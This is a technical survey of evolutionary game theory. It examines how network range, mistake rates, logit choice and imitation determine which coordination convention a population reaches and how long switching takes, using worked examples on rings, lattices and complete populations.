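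Players with only one neighbour can change the result. In a star, 100 players each interact only with one central player. If the central player errs and the others revise before it does, all 100 switch to the option it chose by mistake, whichever that is. One mistake can therefore lead from either convention to the other, so both are long-run outcomes. In the conflict game, this makes the better option a long-run outcome in the star, which it is not in the ring or the complete population.

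Players with one neighbour do not always have this effect. Opolot proves that the risk-dominant option is the only long-run outcome if the network is at least seven steps across and its contagion threshold is at least the option's critical share. Opolot redefines this threshold for finite networks. If nobody has more than three neighbours, the threshold is at least one third, which is high enough for both games.

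Players in all these models react only to what others are doing now. Nax and Newton let players think ahead, to varying depths, about how others will respond, and find that the risk-dominant convention remains the most stable. But adding players who choose entirely at random can produce more than one long-run outcome.

### If players err less when things go well

Counting mistakes makes sense only if mistakes are about equally rare everywhere. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, doubt that they are. Economists often interpret mistakes as experiments, and people have less reason to experiment when they are doing well. In the conflict game, players at the better convention already earn 90, the most the game offers, while those at the safe convention earn 80 and could hope for more. If mistakes are calculation errors instead, people presumably make more of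 them in complicated situations.

Weidenholzer's survey gives an example with 101 players who all interact with one another and a risk-dominant option whose critical share is 2/5. If every mistake has probability ε, it takes 40 mistakes to move the population to this option and 60 to move it away, so the risk-dominant convention is the long-run outcome. If players at the payoff-dominant convention instead err with probability ε², the 40 mistakes needed to leave that convention have a joint probability of about ε⁸⁰, while the 60 needed to leave the risk-dominant one still have a probability of about ε⁶⁰. Leaving the risk-dominant convention is then more likely, and the long-run outcome switches to the payoff-dominant one.

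Unequal mistake rates can overturn the original result only if the ratio between them grows without limit as ε shrinks. Rates of ε and ε² meet this condition. If ε is one in a hundred, ε² is one in ten thousand, and the ratio keeps growing as ε falls. Bergin and Lipman point out that the original result would stand if players at one convention erred half as often as at the other, or in any other fixed proportion. In their example, which also has a critical share of 2/5, the outcome reverses in a large population once the rate at the payoff-dominant convention falls faster than ε to the power 3/2. In the conflict game, the power would have to exceed 70/30, or about 2.3.

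They also prove that, with suitably chosen mistake rates, any long-run behaviour that is possible without mistakes can be the predicted outcome when mistakes are added. Adding mistakes therefore selects a convention only if we assume something about how mistake rates vary. Several economists have since proposed such assumptions. Norman lists models with varying mistake rates in which the risk-dominant option is still selected under certain conditions, and cites a 1999 result by Blume that covers a large class of them, provided the mistakes satisfy a symmetry condition.

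The objection is much weaker on the ring. Suppose players at the better convention of the conflict game err with probability ε³, and players at the safe convention with probability ε. In a complete population of 101, leaving better has a probability of about ε⁹⁰ and leaving safe about ε⁷⁰, so better wins. On a ring with k = 1, leaving better takes only one mistake, with probability ε³, while leaving safe takes 51 and has a probability of about ε⁵¹, so safe wins easily. Here the claim about local interaction is true even of the long-run outcome, because only the ring ends up on the inferior option.

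Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi, in *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations*, prove a general version of this reply. For any given pattern of mistake rates, there is a population size above which the risk-dominant option is the only long-run outcome under local interaction. This is because the number of mistakes needed to establish that option stays the same as the population grows, while the number needed to displace it rises. If the ring's size is fixed first, Bergin and Lipman can still find mistake rates that reverse the outcome, though with 101 players and k = 1 the rate at the better convention would have to fall faster than ε⁵¹.

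### More than two options

With three or more options, the ring and the complete population can have different long-run outcomes even if all mistakes are equally likely. The table shows one player's earnings in such a game, which Weidenholzer's survey takes from Young.

| Three-option game | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player plays A | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Player plays B | 5 | 7 | 5 |
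| Player plays C | 0 | 0 | 6 |

In a complete population of 101 players, the long-run outcome is B, which has a payoff of 7, because leaving the B convention takes 40 mistakes and leaving the A convention takes 38. The easiest way to leave A is for 38 players to choose C by mistake. Each of the others then has 62 partners on A and 38 on C, so they switch to B, which earns 5 on average, compared with 4.96 for A.

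On a ring with k = 1, the long-run outcome is A, which has a payoff of 8. A player with one neighbour on A and one on B gets 13 from A and 12 from B, so a single mistake can move the population from B to A. One mistake can also move it from C to B, but no single mistake moves it away from A permanently. In this game, the population ends up on the best of the three options under local interaction and on the second best under global interaction.

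This cannot happen if one option is half-dominant, meaning that it is the only best response whenever at least half the neighbours play it, whatever the rest play. A half-dominant option is the long-run outcome both on a large enough ring and in a large complete population. With two options, half-dominance is the same as risk dominance. In the three-option game, A does better than either rival in a two-way comparison but is not half-dominant, because B earns more than A does against an even mixture of A and C. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer showed that, with three options on a ring with k = 1, an option that wins every two-way comparison is the long-run outcome. With more than three options, this may not hold, and different options can even coexist in the long run.

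The third option can change the outcome even if no sensible player would ever choose it. Kim and Wong (2010), in *Long-run equilibria with dominated strategies*, prove that adding one option that is always worse than all the others can make any convention of the original game the long-run outcome, provided that nobody who fails to match there does equally well. The conflict game can be extended in this way:

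| Extended conflict game | Partner plays safe | Partner plays better | Partner plays third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player plays safe | 80 | 60 | −14,000 |
| Player plays better | 10 | 90 | −7,000 |
| Player plays third | −21,000 | −21,000 | −21,000 |

Suppose one member of a complete population of 101 chooses the third option by mistake while everyone else plays safe. Each of the others would earn a total of −6,080 by staying with safe and −6,010 by switching to better, so they all switch. The player who erred then switches to better too. One mistake is now enough to move the population from safe to better, while moving it back still takes 30, so better is the long-run outcome. The example is rather artificial, because the losses must be this large for one partner to outweigh the other 99, but it shows how much the complete-population result depends on leaving such options out of the game.

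On a ring with k = 1, the same mistake affects only the two neighbours. They switch to better, and the player who erred may follow, but all three then return to safe because the players on either side still use it. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Long-run equilibria, dominated strategies, and local interactions*, shows that at range k such a mistake can convert at most 2k + 1 players, and that they return to safe if k + 1 adjacent players remain on it. The population therefore needs at least one mistake for every 3k + 1 players to leave safe. A half-dominant option of the original game stays the long-run outcome, whatever dominated options we add, if N > (k + 1)(3k + 1).

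With 101 players, this guarantees that safe wins for k up to 5. Weidenholzer's second condition applies when k is at least 10, and the extended game then ends at the better option. At k = 10, five mistakes spaced around the ring are enough to reach everybody, while a return to safe takes at least six, because a player needs six safe neighbours out of 20 to switch back. Neither condition settles the outcome for k from 6 to 9. In this game, a wider neighbourhood changes the long-run outcome from the inferior option to the better one. In the upgrade game, Kim and Wong's method gives a wider neighbourhood the opposite effect, since adding a suitable third option can return a complete population to the old option while a ring with k = 1 stays on the new one.

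## Theory: how long a population stays where it started

Neighbourhood range does not change the long-run outcome of the conflict and upgrade games when all mistakes are equally likely, but it greatly affects how long a population takes to reach that outcome. If leaving a convention takes n simultaneous mistakes, the expected wait is of the order of 1/εⁿ rounds.

Ellison's theorem on radius and coradius also gives an upper bound on this wait, and Weidenholzer uses it to compare the two extremes of range. On a ring, the risk-dominant convention first appears after a wait of order 1/εᵏ at most, whatever the population size, because k adjacent mistakes are always enough to start the spread. In a complete population of N players, the exponent is (N − 1)q, rounded up, where q is the risk-dominant option's critical share. In our two games, every three or four extra players therefore raise the exponent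 by one, which makes the wait 1/ε times as long.

### Waiting times for 101 players

The table gives the order of magnitude of the wait, in rounds, when each player errs with probability 0.01. Each entry is 100 raised to the number of mistakes needed for the change.

| Change of convention | Ring, k = 1 | Complete population |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict game, better to safe | 10² | 10⁶⁰ |
| Conflict game, safe to better | 10¹⁰² | 10¹⁴⁰ |
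| Upgrade game, old to new | 10² | 10⁶⁸ |
| Upgrade game, new to old | 10¹⁰² | 10¹³⁴ |

These estimates are only orders of magnitude, because they ignore how many different sets of players could make the mistakes. On a ring of 101, somebody errs about once a round, so the option is first tried almost immediately and then needs perhaps a few dozen rounds to cover the ring. In the complete population, there are about 4 × 10²⁵ ways to choose the 30 players who err. If everyone revises in every round, the chance that at least 30 err together is about 2 in 10³⁵, so the wait is about 5 × 10³⁴ rounds instead of 10⁶⁰. At one round a second, that is still about 10¹⁷ times the age of the universe. The wait would be shorter, though still hopelessly long, if players revised less often, because mistakes could then accumulate from one round to the next.

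Between the two extremes, the wait lengthens steadily with range. In the conflict game, the wait to reach the safe strategy is on the order of 10² at k = 1, 10⁶ at k = 5 and 10¹² at k = 10. A population on a ring therefore gets there quickly only if neighbourhoods are small.

A complete population is slow to leave its starting strategy only if it is large. With eleven players in the conflict game, three mistakes are enough to move everyone from better to safe, and three or more players make mistakes in the same round about once every 6,400 rounds. A small office where everybody works with everybody is therefore much closer in speed to the ring than to a complete population of a hundred.

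### What the delay does in each game

Suppose a population in the conflict game starts on the better convention. On a ring with k = 1, the players soon switch to safe, the inferior option, and earn 80, and it would take 51 mistakes to bring them back. If everyone interacts with everyone, the long-run outcome is also safe, but the players keep earning 90 for longer than any society could last. This is the strongest theoretical case for the claim that local interaction traps players on the inferior option and global interaction does not.

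The same arithmetic has the opposite effect in the upgrade game. On a complete network, where everyone interacts with everyone else, a population that starts on the old option will in practice stay there forever, although everyone would earn twice as much on the new one. On a ring, where players interact only with nearby neighbours, the population leaves the old option within a few dozen rounds.

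If the population starts on the risk-dominant option, range hardly matters, because leaving that option takes at least 51 mistakes in either game and on either network. A population that starts on safe in the conflict game is therefore stuck there whether interaction is local or global. Global interaction can preserve a good convention in this game but does not help to establish one.

Ellison concluded that history largely determines play in a large population with uniform matching, while evolutionary forces may determine it where people interact with a few neighbours. Economists call this dependence on history path dependence, and their usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. Whether path dependence is harmful depends on which convention the population started with.

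### When costly mistakes are rarer

So far, a ruinous mistake has been as likely as a nearly harmless one. Logit choice, which Blume introduced into the study of these games, makes mistakes rarer the more they cost. A player chooses each option with a probability proportional to e raised to β times its payoff. The number β measures how strongly players respond to payoffs. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they approach exact best response. In the upgrade game, if a share x of the neighbours play new, the probability of choosing new is

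e^(2βx) / (e^(2βx) + e^(β(1 − x))).

When nobody else plays new, this equals 1/(1 + e^β), which we call the initial error rate. The table compares logit choice at an initial error rate of 5 per cent with uniform mistakes at the same rate.

| Share of neighbours on new | Chance of choosing new, uniform mistakes | Chance of choosing new, logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| One quarter | 5% | 32% |
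| One half | 95% | 81% |
| All | 95% | 99.7% |

When a quarter of a player's neighbours use new, old is still the best response, but its payoff is only 0.75, compared with 0.5 for new. Because this gap is small, a player following logit choice still chooses new almost a third of the time. Early adopters therefore make further adoption more likely well before they reach the critical share.

To see how this affects the wait, we can add up the losses that players accept as the population moves from the old option to the new one. On a ring with k = 1, the first adopter gives up a payoff of 1. The next player has one neighbour on each option and gains by adopting, so the total loss is 1. In a complete population of 101, the first adopter also gives up 1, the second 0.97, the third 0.94 and so on, until the 34th gives up almost nothing. These losses add up to about 17.

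As mistakes become very rare, the wait grows like e^β raised to the power of this total. The exponent for the complete population is about 17 under logit choice, half the 34 under uniform mistakes, while for the ring it stays at 1. For the move from better to safe in the conflict game, the same sum is 15.5 times the first player's loss, instead of 30. At an initial error rate of 1 per cent, and allowing for all the sets of players who might adopt early, the complete population takes about 400 million revisions per player to leave the old option, which is far fewer than with uniform mistakes but still much too many.

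### Few neighbours are not enough

The ring and the complete population differ in more than the number of neighbours, so comparing them cannot show which difference causes the delay. Montanari and Saberi (2018), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, identify the cause for logit choice on any network. They consider converting the players to the risk-dominant option one at a time. At each stage they count the links between converted and unconverted players and subtract an amount for the option's advantage. The barrier is the highest value this reaches, using the order of conversion that keeps that value as low as possible. The waiting time grows exponentially with the barrier of the part of the network that is hardest to convert.

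For networks of N players, they find:

| Network | Height of the barrier |
|---|---|
| Ring, lattice or similar, with links of limited length | Stays bounded as N grows |
| Lattice with extra links, mostly short | Grows at least like log N / log log N |
| Lattice with extra links, many of them long | Grows in proportion to N |
| Random regular network | Grows in proportion to N |

The last two results require that the risk-dominant option's advantage is not too large. On random regular networks, both of our games meet this condition when everyone has at least four neighbours, but not when everyone has three, because one adopter among three neighbours is enough to make it a best response to adopt the risk-dominant option.

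On a lattice where everyone has four neighbours, a block of adopters may shrink or grow through mistakes, but once it passes a certain size, it usually expands at a steady speed. This size doesn't depend on the population, and a larger lattice has more places where such a block can form. On a random network where everyone also has four neighbours, any modest group of adopters has many links to non-adopters and few within itself, so most of its members have reason to switch back. The option can sustain itself only once adopters are a sizeable fraction of the population. Montanari and Saberi conclude that the number of neighbours is not the key property.

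Local interaction alone does not make a population leave its starting convention quickly. In the conflict game, a large random network where each player has four neighbours can keep the better convention for a time exponential in its size, much as a complete population does. Players lose the better convention quickly on networks with small, close-knit groups, such as a ring or lattice. In the upgrade game, the random network stays locked in to the old option for a similarly long time.

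Lattices with mostly short extra links fall in between. The risk-dominant option spreads across most of the network much as it does on a plain lattice, but near the end, small, highly connected regions are slow to switch.

Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012) study a broader measure, the mixing time, in *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games*. This is how long a population takes, from any starting point, until the chance of finding it in each state is close to its long-run value. Their upper limit on this time grows exponentially with the network's cutwidth. When the players are placed in a line, each gap between two players is crossed by some number of links. The cutwidth is the largest such number, in the ordering of players that makes this largest number as small as possible.

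On a ring with range k, lining the players up in their natural order gives a cutwidth of at most k(k + 1). This bound is 2 at k = 1, 110 at k = 10 and 2,550 at k = 50, where every player in the ring of 101 neighbours every other. Because players in our games earn the average over their 2k neighbours, we divide the bound by 2k, which leaves (k + 1)/2. The exponent in the upper limit therefore rises linearly with range, from 1 to 25.5. This is only an upper limit on the wait, but the same formula covers every range from local to global interaction.

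Auletta and colleagues also prove lower bounds on the mixing time. In a complete population, the mixing time is exponential in the barrier between the conventions, and the barrier is highest when neither option is risk-dominant. For the ring with k = 1, they treat only games without a risk-dominant option. The mixing time is then at least of order e^(2βδ), where δ is the payoff a player loses with each of the two neighbours by being the only one to leave a convention, and at most of order N log N times that. So the ring mixes quickly even if neither option has an advantage that would help it spread.

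### Enough noise makes every network fast

These waits are long only if mistakes are rare. In a complete population of 101 in the conflict game, raising the uniform mistake rate from 1 to 10 per cent cuts the wait for 30 simultaneous mistakes from 5 × 10³⁴ rounds to about 30 million. At 20 per cent the wait is only about 80 rounds, but a fifth of the players are then ignoring their best response at any moment.

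Araki and Low (2000), in *Noisy Convention Selection with Local Interaction*, simulated local interaction and frequent mistakes together. Waiting times fell significantly and were not necessarily longer in larger populations. The speed of the process depended mainly on how soon the first subgroup converged. However, they also found that both frequent mistakes and local interaction weaken the prediction that one particular convention will prevail.

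Logit choice avoids much of this problem, since players who err often at a weak convention may err rarely at a stronger one. Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, use it to bound the expected wait until half the population has adopted the stronger convention. The bound holds on every regular network, however large, if the initial error rate is at least 5 per cent and the payoff gain exceeds 83 per cent.

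Kreindler and Young's proof relies on the fact that, in a regular network, the average player's share of adopting neighbours equals the share of adopters in the whole population, however the adopters are arranged. They combine this with the shape of the logit curve to find the lowest average rate of adoption that any arrangement could produce. If that rate exceeds the current share of adopters whenever fewer than half have adopted, adoption tends to rise from every such state, and no arrangement of players can hold it back for long.

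The gain in their formula compares what a player would lose by being the only one to leave each convention. In the upgrade game these losses are 2 and 1, a gain of 100 per cent in favour of new. In the conflict game they are 70 at safe and 30 at better, a gain of 133 per cent in favour of safe. Both games pass the threshold. At a 5 per cent initial error rate, the formula for regular networks puts the expected wait for new in the upgrade game at no more than about 76 revisions per player, and the wait for safe in the conflict game at no more than about 35.

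A complete population is a regular network, so both limits apply to it. With this much noise, it abandons the old option in the upgrade game even without small neighbourhoods. It also abandons the better convention in the conflict game, so global interaction no longer gives the protection it seemed to offer. Kreindler and Young use "innovation" for the option that spreads, but they note that it need not give everyone a higher payoff.

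How long a population stays where it started depends heavily on the amount of noise. In a large complete population playing the upgrade game, a 1 per cent initial error rate raises adoption of new to about 1.2 per cent, where it stops because as many people abandon new as adopt it. At 5 per cent there is no such stopping point. The few who adopt by mistake reduce the payoff others lose by adopting, which makes further mistakes likely enough to keep the share rising until nearly everyone has adopted.

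Kreindler and Young extend the result to networks where people have different numbers of neighbours, if we weight each adopter by their number of neighbours. In their example, a new communication technology is twice as good as the old one, as in the upgrade game. If people reconsider once a week and initially choose the best response nine times out of ten, the new technology is in wide use in less than seven months on any network. An earlier limit of this kind, by Peyton Young, required the payoff gain to exceed the largest number of neighbours anyone has, minus two, so with ten neighbours the gain had to be more than 800 per cent.

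Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2019), in *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, count every adopter equally and allow one-way influence, changing links and several competing innovations. They replace logit with a broad class of random payoff shocks. Let r(x) be the chance of choosing the innovation when a share x of one's neighbours use it. Their condition is that r(x) exceeds x times r(1) for every x between 0 and 1. The condition fails if the innovation's advantage is small compared with the benefit of matching, or if the shocks vary too little.

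When the condition holds, they draw the highest straight line that stays below the response curve and meets it at x = 1. Let L be the line's height at x = 0 and p the share at which it crosses the diagonal. The expected wait until a share q′ below p has adopted is then at most

(7.2/L) × (1 + ln(p/(p − q′))).

This comes to about 1,000 revisions per player for half the population in the upgrade game, at a 5 per cent initial error rate. That is much looser than Kreindler and Young's 76 for regular networks, but it covers networks that their result does not.

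Network structure can still make a behaviour spread much faster than these limits. In *The dynamics of social innovation*, Young finds that local clustering greatly increases the speed. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2025) describes the choice between clustered and random networks as one between reinforcement and reach. Clustered ties expose a person to several adopters at once, while random ties carry the behaviour to new people instead of repeating the exposure.

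When noise is too low for the general results, Arieli and colleagues prove that the wait on regular networks can grow exponentially with the number of neighbours. This happens if a player is still less likely to adopt than the target share when that share of their neighbours has adopted. The wait is at least e^(cd)/N, where d is the number of neighbours, c is a positive constant and N is the population size, so the bound is informative only when d is large compared with log N. If d stays fixed, a population divided into separate groups of d + 1 players can adopt quickly at any size, because each group can leave the starting strategy through its own members' mistakes.

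How long the new convention lasts also depends on the network. Arieli and colleagues show that, under the conditions of their main result, adoption in a large regular network stays high for a time exponential in the network's size. On a star network, adoption rises quickly but soon falls below half again, because the other players tend to follow when the central player switches back.

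## Theory: copying successful players

A player using best response works out which option would give them a higher payoff in their own position, while an imitator looks at the payoffs other players have received in theirs. The two methods can favour different options because a player and their neighbour don't have exactly the same neighbours.

Suppose a player in the conflict game has five neighbours on each side. Everyone to the right chooses better and everyone to the left chooses safe. The player would earn 70 from safe and 50 from better, so safe is the best response. But the neighbour five places to the right has nine better partners out of ten and earns 82, while no safe player earns more than 80. An imitator therefore switches to better and loses 20 until others follow. Vicario (2021), in *Imitation and Local Interactions*, describes such a switch as a short-run loss that may lead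 a population to the better convention in the long run.

Unless stated otherwise, the players below copy the option of the highest earner they can see, themselves included, and occasionally make mistakes.

### Everyone at once, or one stranger at a time

In a complete population, players who choose the same option earn the same because they face the same mix of partners. Copying the highest earner is then almost the same as playing a best response, so safe remains the long-run outcome in the conflict game, as Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model predicts.

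Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching*, changed one feature of this model by having players meet in random pairs and compare the payoffs they actually received. With this change, the long-run outcome switches to the better option.

Two players are enough to shift the population from safe to better, if they happen to meet. Suppose 100 players all choose safe, and two of them switch to better by mistake. They have one chance in 99 of meeting each other. If they don't meet, each earns 10 and returns to safe. If they do meet, each earns 90 while everyone else earns 80, and every player who revises next copies them. After that, players who choose better are common and keep meeting one another.

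Returning to safe takes many more mistakes. As long as two players who choose better meet, 90 remains the highest payoff players can see. Safe can take over only if no such pair forms, so at least 50 of the 100 players must choose safe by mistake, and each of the others must meet one of them. This count comes from Weidenholzer's survey, which simplifies the model by letting players copy the single highest earner. (The survey's formal statement of the result names the risk-dominant convention, but its proof establishes the payoff-dominant one.) In Robson and Vega-Redondo's own version, players copy the option with the higher average payoff. Safe then needs only 28 mistakes in the conflict game, provided all 28 players meet partners who choose better. That is still far more than the two mistakes needed in the other direction, and the number rises with the population.

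Players also switch to the better strategy quickly. If each player tries it by mistake with probability 0.01, two such players meet about once every 200 rounds in a population of 100, and more often in a larger one. When everyone plays everyone, the switch would require dozens of simultaneous mistakes in the same population.

This result relies on players treating a lucky payoff as evidence that an option is good. With only one other better player among 99 possible partners, better earns 10.8 on average, and anyone who calculated expected payoffs would stay with safe. When interaction is global, players can also settle on better without random pairing. *When are efficient conventions selected in networks?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi, 2021) cites an earlier result by Alós-Ferrer that imitators who play everyone also end up on the efficient option if they remember payoffs from enough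 past rounds.

### Two neighbours on a ring

On a ring with k = 1, neither option in the conflict game spreads by itself. Where a long stretch of safe players meets a long stretch of better players, the last better player earns 50 but has a neighbour who also plays better and earns 90, so they keep playing better. The first safe player earns 70 and has neighbours earning 80 from safe and 50 from better, so they keep playing safe. The border therefore stays where it is until a player beside it makes a mistake, whereas under best response safe would advance by one place every round.

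The safe option can survive in a smaller group than the better option can. A single player choosing the safe option among players choosing the better one earns 60, while its two neighbours earn 50 each. It sees nobody earning more, so it keeps its choice. A single player choosing the better option among safe players earns 10 and switches immediately. Two adjacent players choosing the better option earn 50 each next to safe players who earn 70, so they switch too. Three can keep the better option, because the one in the middle earns 90 and the other two copy it.

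One mistake is thus enough to leave the better convention, while leaving the safe convention takes three. Once both options are present, further mistakes can move the borders between them one place at a time in either direction. Vicario proves that one mistake is enough to leave any mixed resting state, so only the two conventions can be long-run outcomes. The long-run outcome is the convention that takes more mistakes to leave, which in the conflict game is the safe one. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2006) first analysed this model in *Imitation, local interactions, and efficiency* and found that, with two neighbours, the risk-dominant option is always the long-run outcome when it differs from the payoff-dominant one.

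In the upgrade game, two adjacent new players among old ones each earn 1, as much as any old player, so they can keep playing new. Old players among new ones need a group of three to do the same. New, the better option, is therefore the long-run outcome at k = 1, as it is in a complete population and under random pairing.

This does not hold for every game in which the better option is also risk-dominant. Chen, Chow and Wu (2012), in *Imitation, local interaction, and efficiency*, find that when each player has two neighbours, the long-run outcome in such games can be the risk-dominant option, the other option or a mixture. A mixture can persist when the inferior option does well against the better one. Suppose two players earn 10 each if both choose the better option and 3 each if both choose the inferior one. If they choose differently, the one with the inferior option earns 6 and the other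 earns 0. A lone inferior player among better ones then earns 6 and sees two neighbours who earn 5 on average, so has no reason to change. Those neighbours each see somebody earning 10, so they don't change either. One mistake leads from the better convention to this state and one mistake leads back, so the population keeps drifting between them.

### Why a wider neighbourhood can help

At k = 1, a safe player at the border sees only one player who chooses the better action, and that player is the least successful of the better group because it has a safe neighbour. As the range widens, the safe player can see further into the group, to players whose partners almost all choose the better action.

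In a block of 2k better players on a ring of safe ones, the two players in the middle each have 2k − 1 better partners and one safe partner, so they earn 90 − 40/k on average. A safe player next to the block can see one of them, and can also see a player k places the other way who has only safe partners and earns 80. The block therefore grows if 90 − 40/k exceeds 80, that is, if k is greater than 4. The table shows what this condition and Vicario's theorems imply for a ring on which players see exactly as far as they interact.

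| Range k | Earnings in the middle of the block | Long-run outcome in the conflict game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Safe |
| 2 | 70 | Safe |
| 3 | 76.7 | Safe, apart from a possible exception at exact ties |
| 4 | 80 | Undecided, because the payoffs tie |
| 5 | 82 | Better, if N is above 110 |
| 10 | 86 | Better, if N is above 420 |
| 20 | 88 | Better, if N is above 1,640 |

At k = 3 and k = 4, the conflict game's round numbers produce ties that fall between the cases in Vicario's theorems. The tie at k = 3 hardly matters, since safe wins whether its payoffs are slightly higher or slightly lower. The tie at k = 4 matters more, because better would win in a large population if the payoff for matching on it were slightly above 90, and safe would win if that payoff were slightly below 90.

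Weidenholzer's survey gives a simpler threshold, k = 1/(2 − α − β). Here α and β are what safe earns against safe and against better, after rescaling the payoffs so that better earns 1 against better and 0 against safe. The conflict game has α = 0.875 and β = 0.625, which would make the threshold 2. But the formula compares the best-placed better players only with the safe player at the border. At k = 2 both earn 70, yet the safe player at the border also sees a safe player two places back who earns 80. Instead of growing, the block of four better players disappears.

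The survey's formula is correct when safe players earn at least as much against the better option as against the safe one, because the safe players at the border are then the most successful safe players. In the conflict game, safe players earn the most among themselves, so the threshold is higher than the formula gives. Even with this correction, every such game has some range beyond which the better option wins, provided the population is large enough.

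The less the better option gains from matching, the wider the neighbourhood has to be. If α is the larger of the two rescaled payoffs, the block grows once k exceeds 1/(2(1 − α)). With α = 0.875, k must exceed 4. If safe/safe paid 88 instead of 80 in the conflict game, α would be 0.975 and k would have to exceed 20. A small improvement can therefore spread by imitation only where people have many neighbours, because otherwise a single mismatched partner cancels it out.

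### Why the effect fades again

For the better convention to be the long-run outcome, blocks of players using it must be able to grow, and the population must also leave it less easily than it leaves the safe convention. Leaving the safe convention takes at most 2k mistakes, enough to create a block that grows. Leaving the better convention requires mistakes that break up every block of this size, because any surviving block would spread across the ring again. This takes roughly as many mistakes as there are such blocks that fit on the ring, N/(2k). Vicario's proof guarantees the better convention in the long run if N is greater than 2k(2k + 1).

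This condition becomes harder to meet as the range grows, because more players have to try the better option at once to start its spread and fewer separate blocks remain from which it could recover. On a ring of 1,000 players, the better option is certain to win for k from 5 to 15, while the safe option wins at k = 1, k = 2 and k = 500. At k = 500 everyone plays everyone, so users of the better option always have safe partners unless the whole population has stopped playing safe. The others therefore cannot see what the better option earns when its users play only each other.

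For a ring of 101 players, the condition fails at every range above the threshold, since k = 5 already requires at least 111 players. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so safe need not win at those ranges. In *Imitation, network size, and efficiency*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi (2020) found in simulations that the better option often prevails in populations too small to satisfy the original version of the condition, and that its success declines gradually as populations fall further short.

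In the conflict game on a large ring, widening the neighbourhood first moves the population from the inferior option to the better one, and later moves it back. Accounts of the 2006 result do not always describe both changes. In the introduction to their 2021 paper, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues summarise it as "a larger radius favoring risk-dominance". According to the original abstract, the efficient option can win if interactions are "neither global nor limited to the immediate neighbors". The 2021 summary fits the move from a medium range to a complete population, but not the move from two neighbours to a medium range. It also fits their own simulation study of a million runs, in which more interaction generally led to less coordination on the better option.

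### Seeing further than one plays

So far, players on the ring see only those they play with, so the information range m equals k. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2008), in *Contagion and efficiency*, let players see further, which removes the advantage that safe has at short range.

With k = 1 again, three players in a row play better by mistake while the rest of the ring plays safe. The middle player earns 90, the highest possible payoff. With m = 1, only the other two can see this, but with m = 2, the safe player at each end sees it too and switches to better. The middle three of the five now earn 90, so the next safe players switch in turn, and better spreads from the three mistakes around the whole ring.

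The same argument works at any range. In a block of 2k + 1 better players, the one in the middle has only better partners and earns 90. The nearest safe players are k + 1 places away, so they can see this only if m exceeds k. In that case, 2k + 1 mistakes are enough to establish the better option. Removing it takes at least one mistake in every block of 2k + 1 players, or at least N/(2k + 1) in all. Better is therefore the long-run outcome whenever m exceeds k and N exceeds (2k + 1)².

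With 101 players, this covers k from 1 to 4, the ranges at which safe wins or ties in the conflict game when players see only their own partners. Seeing one person further on each side is enough to change the outcome.

The better option now spreads much as the safe, risk-dominant option does under best response, from a starting group whose size does not depend on the size of the population. With k = 1 and a mistake probability of 0.01, three adjacent players on a ring of 101 try the better option in the same round about once every 10,000 rounds. This is slower than the move to the safe option under best response, which takes one mistake, but much faster than any change of convention in a large population where everyone interacts with everyone else.

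The result extends beyond the ring. Weidenholzer's survey reports that the better strategy wins on any network where players see beyond their own partners, as long as the number of neighbourhoods that fit on the network without overlapping exceeds the number of players in the smallest one. A neighbourhood here means a player together with all their neighbours. On a ten-by-ten lattice where each player has four neighbours, a neighbourhood has five members and twenty fit without overlapping, so the condition holds. If every player neighbours every other, one neighbourhood contains everybody and the condition fails. It also fails on a star of any size, because every neighbourhood includes the central player.

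People whose friends talk about their own friends can see beyond their partners, as the model requires. But the model assumes that people see payoffs as well as choices, and see them accurately. It also assumes that they copy the highest earner without checking whether that person's situation resembles their own.

Players may also interact with far more people than they observe. Vicario describes a model by Khan in which players meet random partners from the whole population but see only their network neighbours' payoffs. The better option is always a long-run outcome in this model, and it is the only one if everyone sees at least four others or if everyone sees the same number. When two players who chose the better option happen to meet, they earn 90, and the choice spreads as observers copy them and are copied in turn.

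Luck also matters in a model by Cui that Vicario reviews. Each player compares their own average payoff with what one random neighbour earned against one random partner. A player who chooses the better option gets 90 from a single successful meeting, more than anyone who chooses the safe option can average. Cui finds that players settle on the better option if neighbourhoods are large enough.

Players can fail to settle on the better option when they observe only a small area but their payoffs depend on a wider one. Ille, in *The Dynamics of Norms and Conventions Under Local Interactions and Imitation*, gives the example of farmers in the Indian village of Palanpur, who sowed later than was best for their harvests. A farmer who sowed early alone would lose the seed to birds. The birds ranged over the whole village, but farmers could copy only what they saw on nearby fields. In Ille's simulations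 on a lattice, players become more likely to settle on the risk-dominant option as the area that affects their payoffs grows relative to the area they can observe.

### Corners and edges on a lattice

Ille's main results are for a lattice on which each player has eight neighbours, sees only those eight and copies the most successful. Players make no mistakes and all revise their strategies at the same time, so the outcome depends on the payoffs and the strategies they start with.

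A player whose neighbours all use the same option as they do has no other option to copy. Players therefore switch only at the borders between groups, and the shape of the border determines which payoffs they compare. Just behind a straight border, a player using the safe option has eight neighbours who also use it and earns 80. A player using the better option at the border has five neighbours using the better option and three using the safe one, and earns (5 × 90 + 3 × 10)/8 = 60. Safe players at the border see both payoffs, so they keep the safe option. Players using the better option at the border also keep theirs, because they see someone behind them who earns 90, so the border doesn't move.

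Better can spread more easily at the corner of a block of safe players than across a straight border. The better player diagonally opposite the corner has only one safe neighbour and earns (7 × 90 + 10)/8 = 80. A safe player inside the block earns the same in the conflict game, so the corner player keeps playing safe. If matching on better paid 91, the corner player would switch, which would expose new corners, and the block would shrink until it disappeared. Better would also advance across a straight border only if matching on it paid more than 122.

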